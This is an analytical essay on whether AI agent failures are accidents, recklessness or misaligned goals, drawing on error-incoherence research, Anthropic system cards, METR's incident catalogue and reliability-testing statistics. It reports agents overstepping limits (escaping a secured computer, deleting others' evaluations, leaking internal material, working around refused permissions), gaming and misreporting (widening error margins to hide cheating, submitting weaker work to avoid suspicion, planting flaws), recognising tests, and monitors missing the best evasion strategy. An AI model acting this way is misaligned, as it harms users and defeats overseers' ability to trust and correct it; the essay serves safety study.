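Rerunning a task that went wrong helps tell an accident from a tendency, as it did with Model A and Model B. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, built a measure on the same idea. They found that models' errors vary more between runs when the models reason for longer or take more actions. They predict that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

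A few months later, Anthropic published an account of Claude Mythos Preview that suggests a different conclusion. The model rarely did anything harmful, but when it did, it often seemed to break a rule knowingly in order to finish its work.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Take a coding task that a model attempts many times, and score each program 1 if it passes its test and 0 if it fails. The error is the average squared distance between these scores and the right one, which is 1. It has two parts:

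error = bias² + variance

The bias is the distance between the model's average score and the correct one. The variance measures how widely the scores spread around their average. If the program fails in three runs out of ten, the average is 0.7, so the bias² is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. They add up to an error of 0.30. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the variance's share of the error, here 0.21 / 0.30, or 70%. If the program fails in every run, the error-incoherence is 0. For a set of tasks, they divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

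The same arithmetic works for harmful actions, with 1 for harm and 0, the right result, for no harm. In situation x, the error is then P(harm | x), and the variance is P(harm | x) × (1 − P(harm | x)). Weighting each situation by how often it comes up gives

error-incoherence = 1 − [Σₓ P(x) × P(harm | x)²] / rate

Error-incoherence is 1 minus the chance that a second copy of a model does harm in a situation where the first copy has just done so. It is 0.999999 for Model A, which does harm at random, and close to 0 for Model B, which almost always does harm in a few situations. A low error-incoherence therefore means that failures recur and that other copies in the same situation tend to fail too.

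But error-incoherence measures only the pattern of failures, not their cause. An agent whose goal was to sabotage its users, but which did so in only one run in 10,000, chosen at random to avoid notice, would have an error-incoherence of 99.99%. An agent with no harmful goal that always misread the same odd character in a folder's name would have an error-incoherence of 0.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers mainly used a version based on probabilities:

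error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

In this formula, f is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers in one run, f̄ is their normalised geometric average over all runs, and y puts all the probability on the correct answer. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term corresponds to bias², and the second is the variance. Two other versions of the measure led to similar conclusions.

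### Longer runs and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about a model's attitude to matters such as being switched off. The researchers generally ran each model at least 30 times on each question.

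The researchers sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them. On every task and with every model, errors were more incoherent where the reasoning was longer. Hard questions take longer, so difficulty alone might have produced this result. They therefore also split the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent. The same happened on SWE-bench with runs that took more actions. This is the study's strongest result because it compares runs on the same task. It still doesn't prove that long reasoning causes incoherent errors, since a run may become longer because it has already gone wrong.

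The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU, and their errors on easy questions were more coherent. On the hardest questions, errors became less coherent with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a simple mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

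The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and found that averaging E of them cut the variance to 1/E but didn't change the bias. If variance made up half of the error, averaging 32 answers would nearly halve the total error and reduce the error-incoherence to about 3%. An agent can't average deletions, though, and the researchers say averaging is impractical when actions change the world in ways that can't be undone.

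Hägele and colleagues didn't test why long runs have this effect. One reason they suggest is that random variation accumulates over a series of actions unless something corrects it. As an example of the accidents they expect, they imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, so the plant melts down.

### Objections to the industrial-accident prediction

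Critics argue that the study mostly measured ability, through wrong answers in exams, and then drew conclusions about inclination, which is what a reckless deletion shows. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question in all 30 runs, the error counts as bias, but nobody would say that the model has a misaligned goal. The questions about being switched off are more relevant to inclination, and Sonnet 4 answered one of them differently in nearly every run. But the model only had to answer the question and had no opportunity to resist being switched off.

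Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts that outputs scatter more on complex tasks, but denies that organisations can learn from this which failures to prepare for. The measure requires a known right answer, which benchmarks supply but much real work doesn't. She is most concerned about a model that passes its checks while its outputs drift steadily away from the facts. The formula would count such drift as bias if anyone had the right answers for comparison, so the limitation is in what people can test, not in the formula. Kinne has an interest in the matter because she founded a company with a method for detecting this drift. Her main example is a study which found that 43% of recalls of AI medical devices came within a year of authorisation. This is evidence that approval can miss faults, but not that the devices drifted.

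Another objection is that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise even when both kinds of error shrink. If a model's error is half bias² and half variance, and its successor has a tenth of the variance and a hundredth of the bias², error-incoherence rises from 50% to 91%. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0. Someone who worries about a model with a bad goal needs to know how often it would act on that goal, which the ratio doesn't measure. High variance also isn't necessarily a fault. A capable agent in a contest with people might vary its actions on purpose, as a good poker player does when bluffing.

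Critics also point out that much of the evidence on the effect of size comes from small models. The models that imitated a search program were built for a toy problem, and 32 billion parameters is small for a language model in 2026. In Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

The measure also counts together failures that need different remedies. An agent may read a warning at the start of a long job and no longer take it into account hours later. It may miss a danger that one more check would have revealed. Or it may take full account of the danger and go ahead anyway. Researchers could separate these cases by repeating the warning just before the decision and giving the agent an easy way to ask for more information. If it still took the harmful action after both changes,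 its priorities would be the most likely explanation. One critic predicts that forgotten warnings account for most of the scatter on long tasks, but hasn't tested this.

In reply to some of these points, members of the team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured, which is how consistent a model's errors are across separate runs, and they revised their blog post. Hägele and colleagues now call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" and describe their results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures. They still regard the finding about longer runs as robust. One member also denied that the study assumes deceptive models away, arguing that such a model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which would register as bias. That is true if the model acts on its goal during the tests, but if it behaved well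 until it was in real use, the tests would record no error.

The study's framework can account for recklessness. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into a part that comes from the model missing its training objective and a part that comes from a mismatch between that objective and what people intended. They believe their tasks involved no meaningful mismatch. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that the second part will dominate the bias as models improve. An example would be a model whose training rewards finishing the job more than respecting limits.

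### What Mythos Preview did, and how often

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a few dozen significant incidents from the company's internal use. Nearly all of them, including all the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model. In one case, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, and it took down everyone's similar evaluations despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it put internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. During a test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send the researcher a message. The model did both, then posted details of its escape on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

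Anthropic estimated how common various kinds of conduct were by having automated monitors search the records of internal use and training:

| Conduct | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Trying to get round restrictions to achieve a user's goal | Less than 0.01% of completions |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Less than 0.01% of completions |
| Clearly dishonest behavior | Less than 0.0002% of completions |
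| Transferring data without authorisation | Less than 0.0002% of completions |
| Clearly covering up a violation | Less than one in a million coding transcripts |
| Trying to get round network restrictions during training | About 0.05% of training episodes |
| Succeeding in doing so | About 0.01% of training episodes |

The dishonest behavior included planting flaws in software the model was supposed to examine, then presenting them as flaws it had found. This happened only inside an isolated test system. Anthropic saw no clear case of such dishonesty or of a cover-up in the model's final version.

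These figures count only what the monitors caught, and they use different units. If a run contains 200 completions and each has an independent 0.01% chance of including an attempt to get round a restriction, about 2% of runs would include one. At a rate of 0.0002% per completion, about 0.04% of runs would include dishonest behavior. Anthropic warns that cover-ups might be more common in other kinds of work where there are more obvious opportunities to conceal something.

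The model's attempts to get around restrictions were most common when it lacked access it needed for the task, or when an outage or a bug prevented it from finishing. If such obstacles came up in 1% of completions and accounted for all the attempts, the rate in those situations could be as high as 1%, a hundred times the average. A reckless model would show such a difference, unlike Model A.

In an experiment close to the rerun test, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.6 had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It restarted each session from just before that action and had both models choose what to do next. The models acted destructively again less than half the time, which Anthropic takes as a sign that such behavior is abnormal even in these situations. But a model could repeat an action in far fewer than half the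 reruns and still show a strong tendency. If a model took the action in 10% of reruns but only one in 10,000 completions overall, the action would be a thousand times as likely in that situation as it is overall.

However, the experiment can't show where the tendency began, because each session already contained everything the model had done up to that point. An unlucky choice an hour earlier may have put the model in a position where it was likely to act harmfully. To find out, researchers would have to rerun the whole session from the user's first instruction. If the model rarely reached the same position again, the early choice would look like an accident, even if what followed was predictable.

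### Signs that the model recognised the violation

Anthropic studied Mythos Preview's internal activity with two tools. One breaks the activity into features, which researchers label by the kinds of text that activate them. The other turns the activity into a written description. When earlier versions of the model took forbidden or destructive actions, features associated with rule violations, security risks or concealment were often active, even when the model's written reasoning gave no clear sign of them.

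A single incident can include both an apparent accident and deliberate concealment, so giving it one label can mislead. In one case, an earlier version of a model was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that this was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features associated with cheating and privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the figure it had seen and widened the stated margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspicious.

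A model can recognise a rule without thinking it wrong to break that rule. In another case, a safety program refused the model wider permissions. The model acknowledged that the refusal was right, then tried to get the same result another way until a second refusal stopped it. Features associated with policy violations and secrecy were active during the attempt, but the written description suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate.

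Anthropic also altered some of this activity to test its effect on the model's behavior. In a session where the model had searched for passwords it wasn't supposed to have, strengthening a feature for unsafe and risky code made it stop and refuse. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model continued the task by ordinary means. In other sessions, strengthening patterns associated with calm made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while strengthening patterns associated with frustration or caution had the opposite effect. These results are more consistent with haste than with a hidden purpose. They are also better evidence of a cause than a record of which features were active, because the researchers changed the activity and saw the behavior change.

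Training seems to have contributed as well. Anthropic's researchers cut off sessions just before various kinds of misconduct, then compared how the final model and a version from before its later training continued them. The final model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often, but it concealed things and took destructive actions somewhat less often. In some cases Anthropic traced the misconduct to training data that had reinforced very similar behavior. Hägele and colleagues expect this sort of bias from a poorly chosen training objective. The comparison between the two models is imperfect, because the earlier version isn't meant to work as an agent, and the sessions may already have contained subtle misconduct for it to continue.

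### The search for a hidden goal

Anthropic is "fairly confident" that the incidents were attempts to complete users' tasks by unwanted means. Whenever the model got past network restrictions during training, it used the access only to complete its task. Monitoring of internal use found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term deception. The company doesn't believe any version it tested would have tried to undermine its safeguards more generally.

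Before giving its staff wide access to the model, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking it for serious misalignment. The check found no coherent misaligned goals, but it also missed the most worrying behavior, the model's recklessness, which emerged only in later internal use. The check included too few of the long sessions in which that behavior occurs, so it might also have missed a goal that appears only in such sessions. In addition, about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests showed internal signs that the model considered whether it was being tested. The later monitoring of real work is therefore stronger evidence against a hidden goal than the initial check, but it covers only one company's work over a few weeks.

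Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reported that the newer model took reckless or destructive actions somewhat more often than Claude Opus 4.8. In some cases, internal evidence again indicated that it recognised the actions as violations. The model also sometimes probed the boundaries of its test environment in ways that weren't strictly relevant to the task. This probing is harder to explain as recklessness. It might be a habit from training tasks in which exploring the system helped, but that is only a guess. Anthropic found few examples of even debatably worrying conduct that the model began entirely on its own initiative.

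When Anthropic tested several Claude models on its own systems, all of them occasionally concealed that they had seen data they weren't allowed to use. They were less likely to admit using it when the test described this as "cheating". Mythos 5 was about as dishonest as the others by this measure, but it was much more likely than earlier models to volunteer that it had come across such data. A developer who looked only at concealment would miss that improvement.

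According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it can influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for the model. Under this definition, the overly broad database search would be an ordinary mistake, but the decision to hide the result in the same run would be misaligned. As with Anthropic's measure of coherence, nobody can yet apply this definition reliably.

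Anthropic concludes in that report that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to cause much catastrophic harm. thezvi finds this reasonable for catastrophes, but suspects that Anthropic puts too much weight on its evidence that misaligned actions serve users' goals or aren't systematic. He also cites AI safety researcher Nate Soares's point that a mistake can create misalignment. For example, an agent with no bad goal might train a new model carelessly, and the new model could then acquire a bad goal.

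### A catalogue of deliberate violations

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 incidents by June 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each incident on two four-level scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception covers anything it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. At the lowest level, the agent stays within its task. Further up, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, then ranks the incidents within each level.

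Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent's actions could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. These results fit recklessness that sometimes leads to a cover-up, and they count against skilled, long-term concealment, at least among known incidents.

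The catalogue can't show what share of failures are accidents, because METR included only deliberate violations. An agent that wiped a drive through a mistyped path wouldn't qualify, however much damage it did. The catalogue also isn't a random sample of deliberate violations. After finding more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, METR selected 18 incidents from its own tests because they were the most interesting. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, and 13 of those concern Mythos Preview, so they largely repeat the same evidence. Only three come from OpenAI's publications, and companies shared two anonymously. A developer that publishes incidents will look worse in such a list than one that doesn't. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

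### How much the environment explains

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, avoided this problem by experimenting. They placed 23 language models in 11 test environments and studied how 12 features of those environments affected unsanctioned behavior. Six of the features were strategic, meaning roughly that they should matter to an agent working out how to reach a goal, and the other six were not.

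To estimate the effects, they used Bayesian generalised linear models. When the outcome is simply whether an agent misbehaves, a model of this kind often has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + b₁₂z₁₂

where p is the probability of misbehavior, each z is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and each b is the size of that feature's effect. A b of 0.69 doubles the odds of misbehavior. If misbehavior were as random as Model A's, every b except b₀ would be close to 0. If it came mainly from calculation in pursuit of a goal, the strategic features would have much larger effects than the others.

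Järviniemi and colleagues found that strategic and non-strategic features contributed about equally to explaining the models' behavior. Strategic features were no more or less influential in more capable models, although there was some evidence that sensitivity to conflicts between goals was increasing. These results are hard to explain by chance alone, but they don't look like the result of pure strategy either, because an agent that considered only what it stood to gain would pay much less attention to features irrelevant to its goal.

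The split might not have been even if the researchers had chosen a different 12 features. The models also misbehaved in test environments, where misbehavior had to be common enough to measure, so the mix of causes behind a one-in-a-million action could be quite different.

### Slips, recklessness or a bad goal

The three causes predict different results if someone reruns an incident and changes one condition at a time:

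| Test | Slip | Recklessness | Unwanted goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same situation | The action almost never recurs | It recurs fairly often | It recurs, unless the agent deliberately keeps it rare |
| Remove the obstacle to the task | Little changes | The action mostly disappears | It continues if it still serves the goal |
| Make the action useless for the task | Little changes | The action mostly disappears | It continues if it still serves the goal |
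| Look for internal signs of a violation | There are none before the action | There are often some | There are some, possibly in harmless runs too |

A stable misreading would cause repeated failures, as recklessness would, but the agent's internals would show no sign of a violation. Removing an obstacle would help only if the agent had misread that obstacle.

By these tests, most of the serious incidents that Anthropic describes fit recklessness. They mostly happened when the model met an obstacle, the model used what it gained for its task, and there were often internal signs that it recognised a violation. The attack on Hugging Face mostly fits as well. The cover-ups go beyond recklessness, because hiding a violation does nothing for the user, but they don't require a lasting goal. A model that expects its work to be graded has a reason to hide a violation even if it has no goal beyond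 that run.

Slips seem to explain many of the losses users report. The clearest example is the clean-up that followed links into a developer's real files. Another, according to OpenAI's explanation, is GPT-5.6's deletion of users' home folders. But the same links or settings could cause the same mistakes again, so even these failures may not be as random as Model A's.

No publicly reported incident clearly shows a model with a lasting misaligned goal. The closest cases are the unrequested posts about the escape from the secured computer and Mythos 5's needless probing, and both have more ordinary explanations. Because agents have now done a great deal of monitored work, the absence of clear cases is evidence against such goals. It is much weaker evidence against a goal that a model would act on only in a situation nobody has tested.

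The public record can't show whether slips or reckless actions are more common. Users notice missing files, while developers' monitors mainly detect rule-breaking, so each source overrepresents the failures that are easiest for it to detect. Developers could get a fairer count by randomly sampling all harmful outcomes, including those that involved no rule-breaking, and applying the same reruns to each.

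## Whether a rate can be trusted without knowing its cause

To judge an agent by how often it does harm, a company has to know the rate, and the rate has to stay roughly the same once people rely on the agent. The obvious way to find the rate is to run the agent many times and count. Suppose it completes n independent runs and none does harm. If the true rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be

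(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n clean runs, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about

3 / n

A thousand runs without a harmful action show only that the rate is probably below about three in a thousand. If the rate were any higher, a record this good would turn up less than one time in 20. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion clean runs, or about 4.7 billion runs if one of them fails. An agent that does ten million runs a day would need 300 days to complete three billion. If the company operating it counted real jobs instead of tests, its customers would bear any losses from failures in the meantime.

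### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Engineers who write software for aircraft faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait would be 1.14 million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten at a time.

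Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement in six programs whose failure rates had fallen as testers removed faults. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a person should believe after watching a program run. Someone who knew nothing about it beforehand and has seen it work for t₀ hours without failing should put the chance that it works for another t hours at

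t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one. To conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a billion more hours, someone would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure.

Someone who already has good reasons to trust the program needs to test it less, but most of their confidence then has to come from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers want to show that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but they can test it for only 1,000 hours. To reach that conclusion, they practically have to believe it before they start testing.

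People who hold the disposition view could take this as support, since knowing how a system works seems the natural source of such a belief. The 1993 papers only partly support them. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed the other evidence engineers had, such as good design methods, mathematical proofs and a maker's track record, and found that each kind added only modestly to what testing had shown. A proof, for example, applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Butler and Finelli argue that modelling a program's internal structure also requires an impractical amount of testing.

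The track record is the easiest of these to quantify. If a method has produced n excellent programs in n attempts, and nobody knew anything about the method beforehand, the expected chance that the next program is excellent is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next program isn't excellent. Anthropic argues similarly when it counts the absence of warning signs in earlier Claude models as evidence that Mythos Preview has no dangerous coherent goals. It gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance on its predecessor than earlier models had been on theirs. Littlewood and Strigini had a similar reservation, because nobody can measure how much a new program resembles the old ones.

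### Three billion runs and nobody to read them

AI developers can test on a scale that aircraft makers couldn't. Three billion six-minute runs take 300 million hours, which 100,000 copies of an agent could finish in about four months. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at the pair's earlier paper, notes that fast, cheap computers had made very long tests feasible. It adds that other doubts had become more important as a result, such as whether testers could trust the test equipment and the method for judging whether each result was correct.

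For agents, another AI model often classifies runs as harmful or harmless. If it misses a share m of harmful runs at random, the upper bound on the harmful rate rises from 3/n to 3/(n(1 − m)). Missing half of them only doubles the bound, which matters little when the aim is to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

A monitor's misses are much worse when they aren't random. When a METR staff member tried to get harmful actions past one of Anthropic's monitors, it caught most of the strategies but almost never caught the best one. Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview could reliably exploit such weaknesses. But a clean record from this monitor would be almost no evidence about harm done using that strategy, however many runs it covered. The monitor also misses more in long transcripts. On a set of difficult test cases, it flagged 87% of harmful transcripts, but only 63%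 when 200,000 tokens of harmless text came before the harmful part.

False alarms are a problem too. The monitor flags about 1% of Anthropic's internal traffic. If it flagged 1% of three billion runs, it would raise 30 million alarms. Anthropic's second filter removes 95% of the alarms from the first stage, which would leave 1.5 million. Its researchers read about 50 trajectories a week, so they would need nearly 600 years to review the rest.

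Retraining a model also means counting clean runs from zero again. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that an attempt to repair a fault can introduce a new one, that there is no limit on how much worse this could make the program, and that the only way to rule it out seems to be another long period without failures. The same applies to a developer that retrains an agent after an incident, because the three billion clean runs came from the old version.

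### Estimating rates that are too small to count

Researchers have tried to estimate rare rates from far fewer runs. In February 2025, Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated how likely each query in a sample was to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolated from the largest of these probabilities to forecast the largest among up to a thousand times as many queries. This works if the sample contains some slightly risky queries. If a model is perfectly safe on every query in the sample but almost certain to do harm in one situation outside it, the sample contains no evidence of that situation.

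Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of harm for one query at a time, using a method called importance sampling. They first make an unsafe version of the model. To do this, they compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, take the average difference, and add some of it back while the model is writing. The unsafe version gives harmful answers much more often, and the researchers correct for this by weighting each answer:

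estimated probability of harm = (1/k) × Σ [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y)

Here k is the number of answers sampled from the unsafe version, p(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, q(y) is the same probability for the unsafe version, and h(y) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the original model answers a query harmfully once in 10,000 times, and the unsafe version gives the same harmful answers half the time. Each harmful answer is then 5,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, so it counts for 1/5,000. Among 500 samples, about 250 will be harmful, and the estimate is (250 × 1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would probably include no harmful answers.

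Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from brute-force sampling using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. They checked this against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which is too few to confirm rates far below one in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's internals and an unsafe version of the model that produces the same kinds of harm as the original. If the original has a rare fault that the unsafe version hardly ever shows, the estimate will usually be too low. Because rewording a query can change the probability so much, a precise estimate for one query is a poor guide to the probability for another.

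A method that needs no access to the internals came out in September 2026. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate prompts from random numbers and score how bad each response is. They keep the prompts with the worst responses, vary them slightly, keep the worst of the new ones, and so on. If they keep the worst tenth each time, four rounds take them to the worst one in 10,000. If 30% of the last set then passes the threshold for severe behavior, the estimated probability is

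0.1⁴ × 0.3 = 0.00003

or three in 100,000. In tests on ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they could make such estimates with as few as 200 responses.

The behavior Eshra and colleagues measured was mild: answers that run on far too long and, in the open models, answers that repeat themselves. Length also suits their method, because an answer can be somewhat too long, which gives each round something to build on. The method would have nothing to build on if a model deleted everything in one situation and behaved perfectly in all similar ones. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures are "not … estimates of deployment prevalence", since they apply to artificially generated prompts and change a good deal when the prompts are generated differently.

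These two methods can detect different kinds of failure. Angell and colleagues keep the input fixed and study the randomness in the output, so they could in principle measure Model A's random slips. Eshra and colleagues vary the input and always take the model's most likely output. They would miss Model A's slips, but they might find a situation where Model B acts harmfully if their search came near one.

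OpenAI's replay of real conversations avoids artificial prompts. Williams and colleagues used it to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, and recorded their forecasts before looking at the real figures. Their forecasts for this and two earlier models were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had appeared with GPT-5.1. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

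A simpler forecast, that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, did about as well overall. The replay was more useful where rates had changed, coming closer than the simpler forecast for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rate had moved by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay is limited to fairly common behavior. The researchers set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior at about 0.003% of replies, or 30 in a million, and they leave rarer risks to stress tests. Their main forecasts also left out traffic from OpenAI's coding agents.

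### When the work changes

A model's rate of harmful actions depends on the mix of tasks it is given as well as on the model itself. Littlewood and Strigini similarly warned that nobody knew how to use tests of ordinary software in one environment to predict how it would perform in another.

Model A and Model B both do harm once in a million runs. If testers draw three million jobs at random from the company's real work, each model has about a 5% chance of passing without a failure. But if the testers write their own jobs and happen to leave out the few situations in which Model B does harm, Model B will pass however many jobs they run.

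Suppose the company reorganises its files, and the situations that trigger Model B's deletions become 1,000 times as common. Model B's rate rises to one in a thousand, while Model A's stays the same. At ten million runs a day, Model B would go from about ten deletions a day to about 10,000.

People who hold the reliability view have a good answer to this. If no situation becomes more than K times as common as it was during the test, the new rate can be at most K times the old one, whatever causes the harm, because each term in the sum that gives the rate grows by a factor of at most K. A company could therefore build in a safety margin and monitor how its agents' work changes, without knowing why they fail.

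This margin requires much more testing, though. A company that wanted to stay below one in a billion, and thought some kinds of job might become 1,000 times as common, would have to show a rate below one in a trillion, which takes three trillion clean runs. The argument fails for situations that never came up in the test, because no finite K covers an increase from zero. No two jobs are identical, so the company has to decide which new jobs count as the same kind as the old ones. That depends on the cause. Folder names matter if the agent misreads them, and whether a job runs during working hours matters if the agent misbehaves when nobody is watching.

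Researchers can measure how much the work changes in practice. Williams and colleagues found that most of their largest errors came from differences between their simulation and OpenAI's real systems, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, their largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. So for common chatbot faults, use changed little enough between versions that the old conversations remained a good guide. This is evidence for the reliability view, but it doesn't cover a situation that comes up once in a million conversations, or an agent that gets new tools.

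### The audit that missed a misaligned model

Anthropic has tested its pre-release audits on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. The most recent one put bugs and flaws into code, but only after people had used it in several separate sessions with the same memory file, where it could store notes between sessions. The audit didn't find this behavior, even though Anthropic hadn't trained the model to hide it or to avoid mentioning it in other situations.

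Anthropic says the result is consistent with its view that an audit can miss behavior that rarely or never occurs during the audit or in trial use by its staff. Anthropic's actual work at the time did not use the memory files in a way that would have triggered the behavior. If Mythos Preview had had the same fault, it would have done no harm until the company introduced something new, such as a different tool. A measured rate of zero would have been correct until then, and would have become wrong without any change in the model. This is a realistic version of Model B, and an audit meant to find dispositions did no better at detecting it than a count of failures would have.

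The rest of Anthropic's evidence is more encouraging. Its monitors detected the harmful behavior when it occurred, and its training-data checks flagged the data Anthropic had used to create the fault. Audits had also found the misaligned models in its earlier exercises, although only one major exercise had involved great effort to hide the fault. In another exercise, a fully automated audit identified seven of ten models that had been instructed to behave oddly. One of the three it missed was secretly doing poor research, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability.

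thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, thinks the failed audit confirms that fairly simple strategies would get a misaligned model through all of Anthropic's tests, if it arrived at them during training and nobody noticed. He nevertheless accepts Anthropic's judgment of Mythos Preview itself. The exercise does show that such a model could pass. But Anthropic had to teach the model its strategy, so the exercise isn't evidence that ordinary training would produce one, and the condition that nobody notices is a substantial one given that the training monitors flagged the data.

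### Dispositions are inferred from behavior too

The failed audit points to a difficulty for the disposition view, which is that nobody can observe a disposition directly. Researchers infer it from a model's behavior in tests, its written reasoning, and what they can make out of its internal activity, and each of these can mislead them.

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that every model it tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when asked to. Neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research in these scenarios without being told to, but the institute says it can't rule out that they behaved well because they knew it was a test. A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted, but Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* points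 out that Mythos Preview often suspected a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Mythos Preview's written reasoning is also a weaker guide because a technical error made the reward in 8% of its training episodes depend partly on that reasoning, which could have taught the model to write what graders like to read. And in one test of research ability, the model had several solutions that were unfairly good and submitted a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious.

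Anthropic tried to measure how much Mythos Preview's behavior depends on suspecting a test by suppressing the internal activity associated with that suspicion. The model became somewhat more willing to go along with harmful instructions, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. These results are somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic didn't use the technique in its most realistic audits and has no direct evidence that the technique would expose a model that behaved well only when it thought it was being tested.

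Counting failures has an advantage over auditing here. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as rarely in replayed conversations as in real use, and much more often in traditional tests. A developer who replays real conversations therefore has less reason to worry that the model is behaving well only because it suspects a test, even though the result is only a failure rate.

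Monitoring a model's real work avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it may come too late. Anthropic argues that a model that attacked only rarely would still tend to reveal itself, because it couldn't easily arrange to attack exactly once. If it decides independently at each opportunity, the number of attacks roughly follows a Poisson distribution. Even a model with its rate perfectly tuned to average one attack has only a 37% chance of attacking exactly once. It has a 37% chance of never attacking and a 26% chance of attacking at least twice, which would give monitors a second chance to catch it.

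This helps when people can repair the damage, and Anthropic uses the argument for such cases. It helps much less if one attack is enough to cause damage that people can't repair. At that rate, about 58% of the models that attack at all do so only once.

### What would let either claim stand alone

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) observes that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to specify what it covers. If the claim is narrow enough, a rate can be trusted without knowing its cause. Suppose a company claims that one version of its agent, with a fixed set of permissions and doing one kind of clean-up job, permanently deletes records in fewer than one run in a million. Three million runs with no permanent deletions, on a random sample of those jobs, would support the claim. A simple program could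 check afterwards whether the records still exist, so nobody would have to trust an AI grader. The company would have to refuse other kinds of jobs and repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

This would be enough for a company that does 1,000 such runs a year, since its chance of losing the records would be below 0.1% a year. But a rate of one in a million would be far too high for an agent that does ten million varied runs a day, and no existing method can establish a much lower rate for work that keeps changing.

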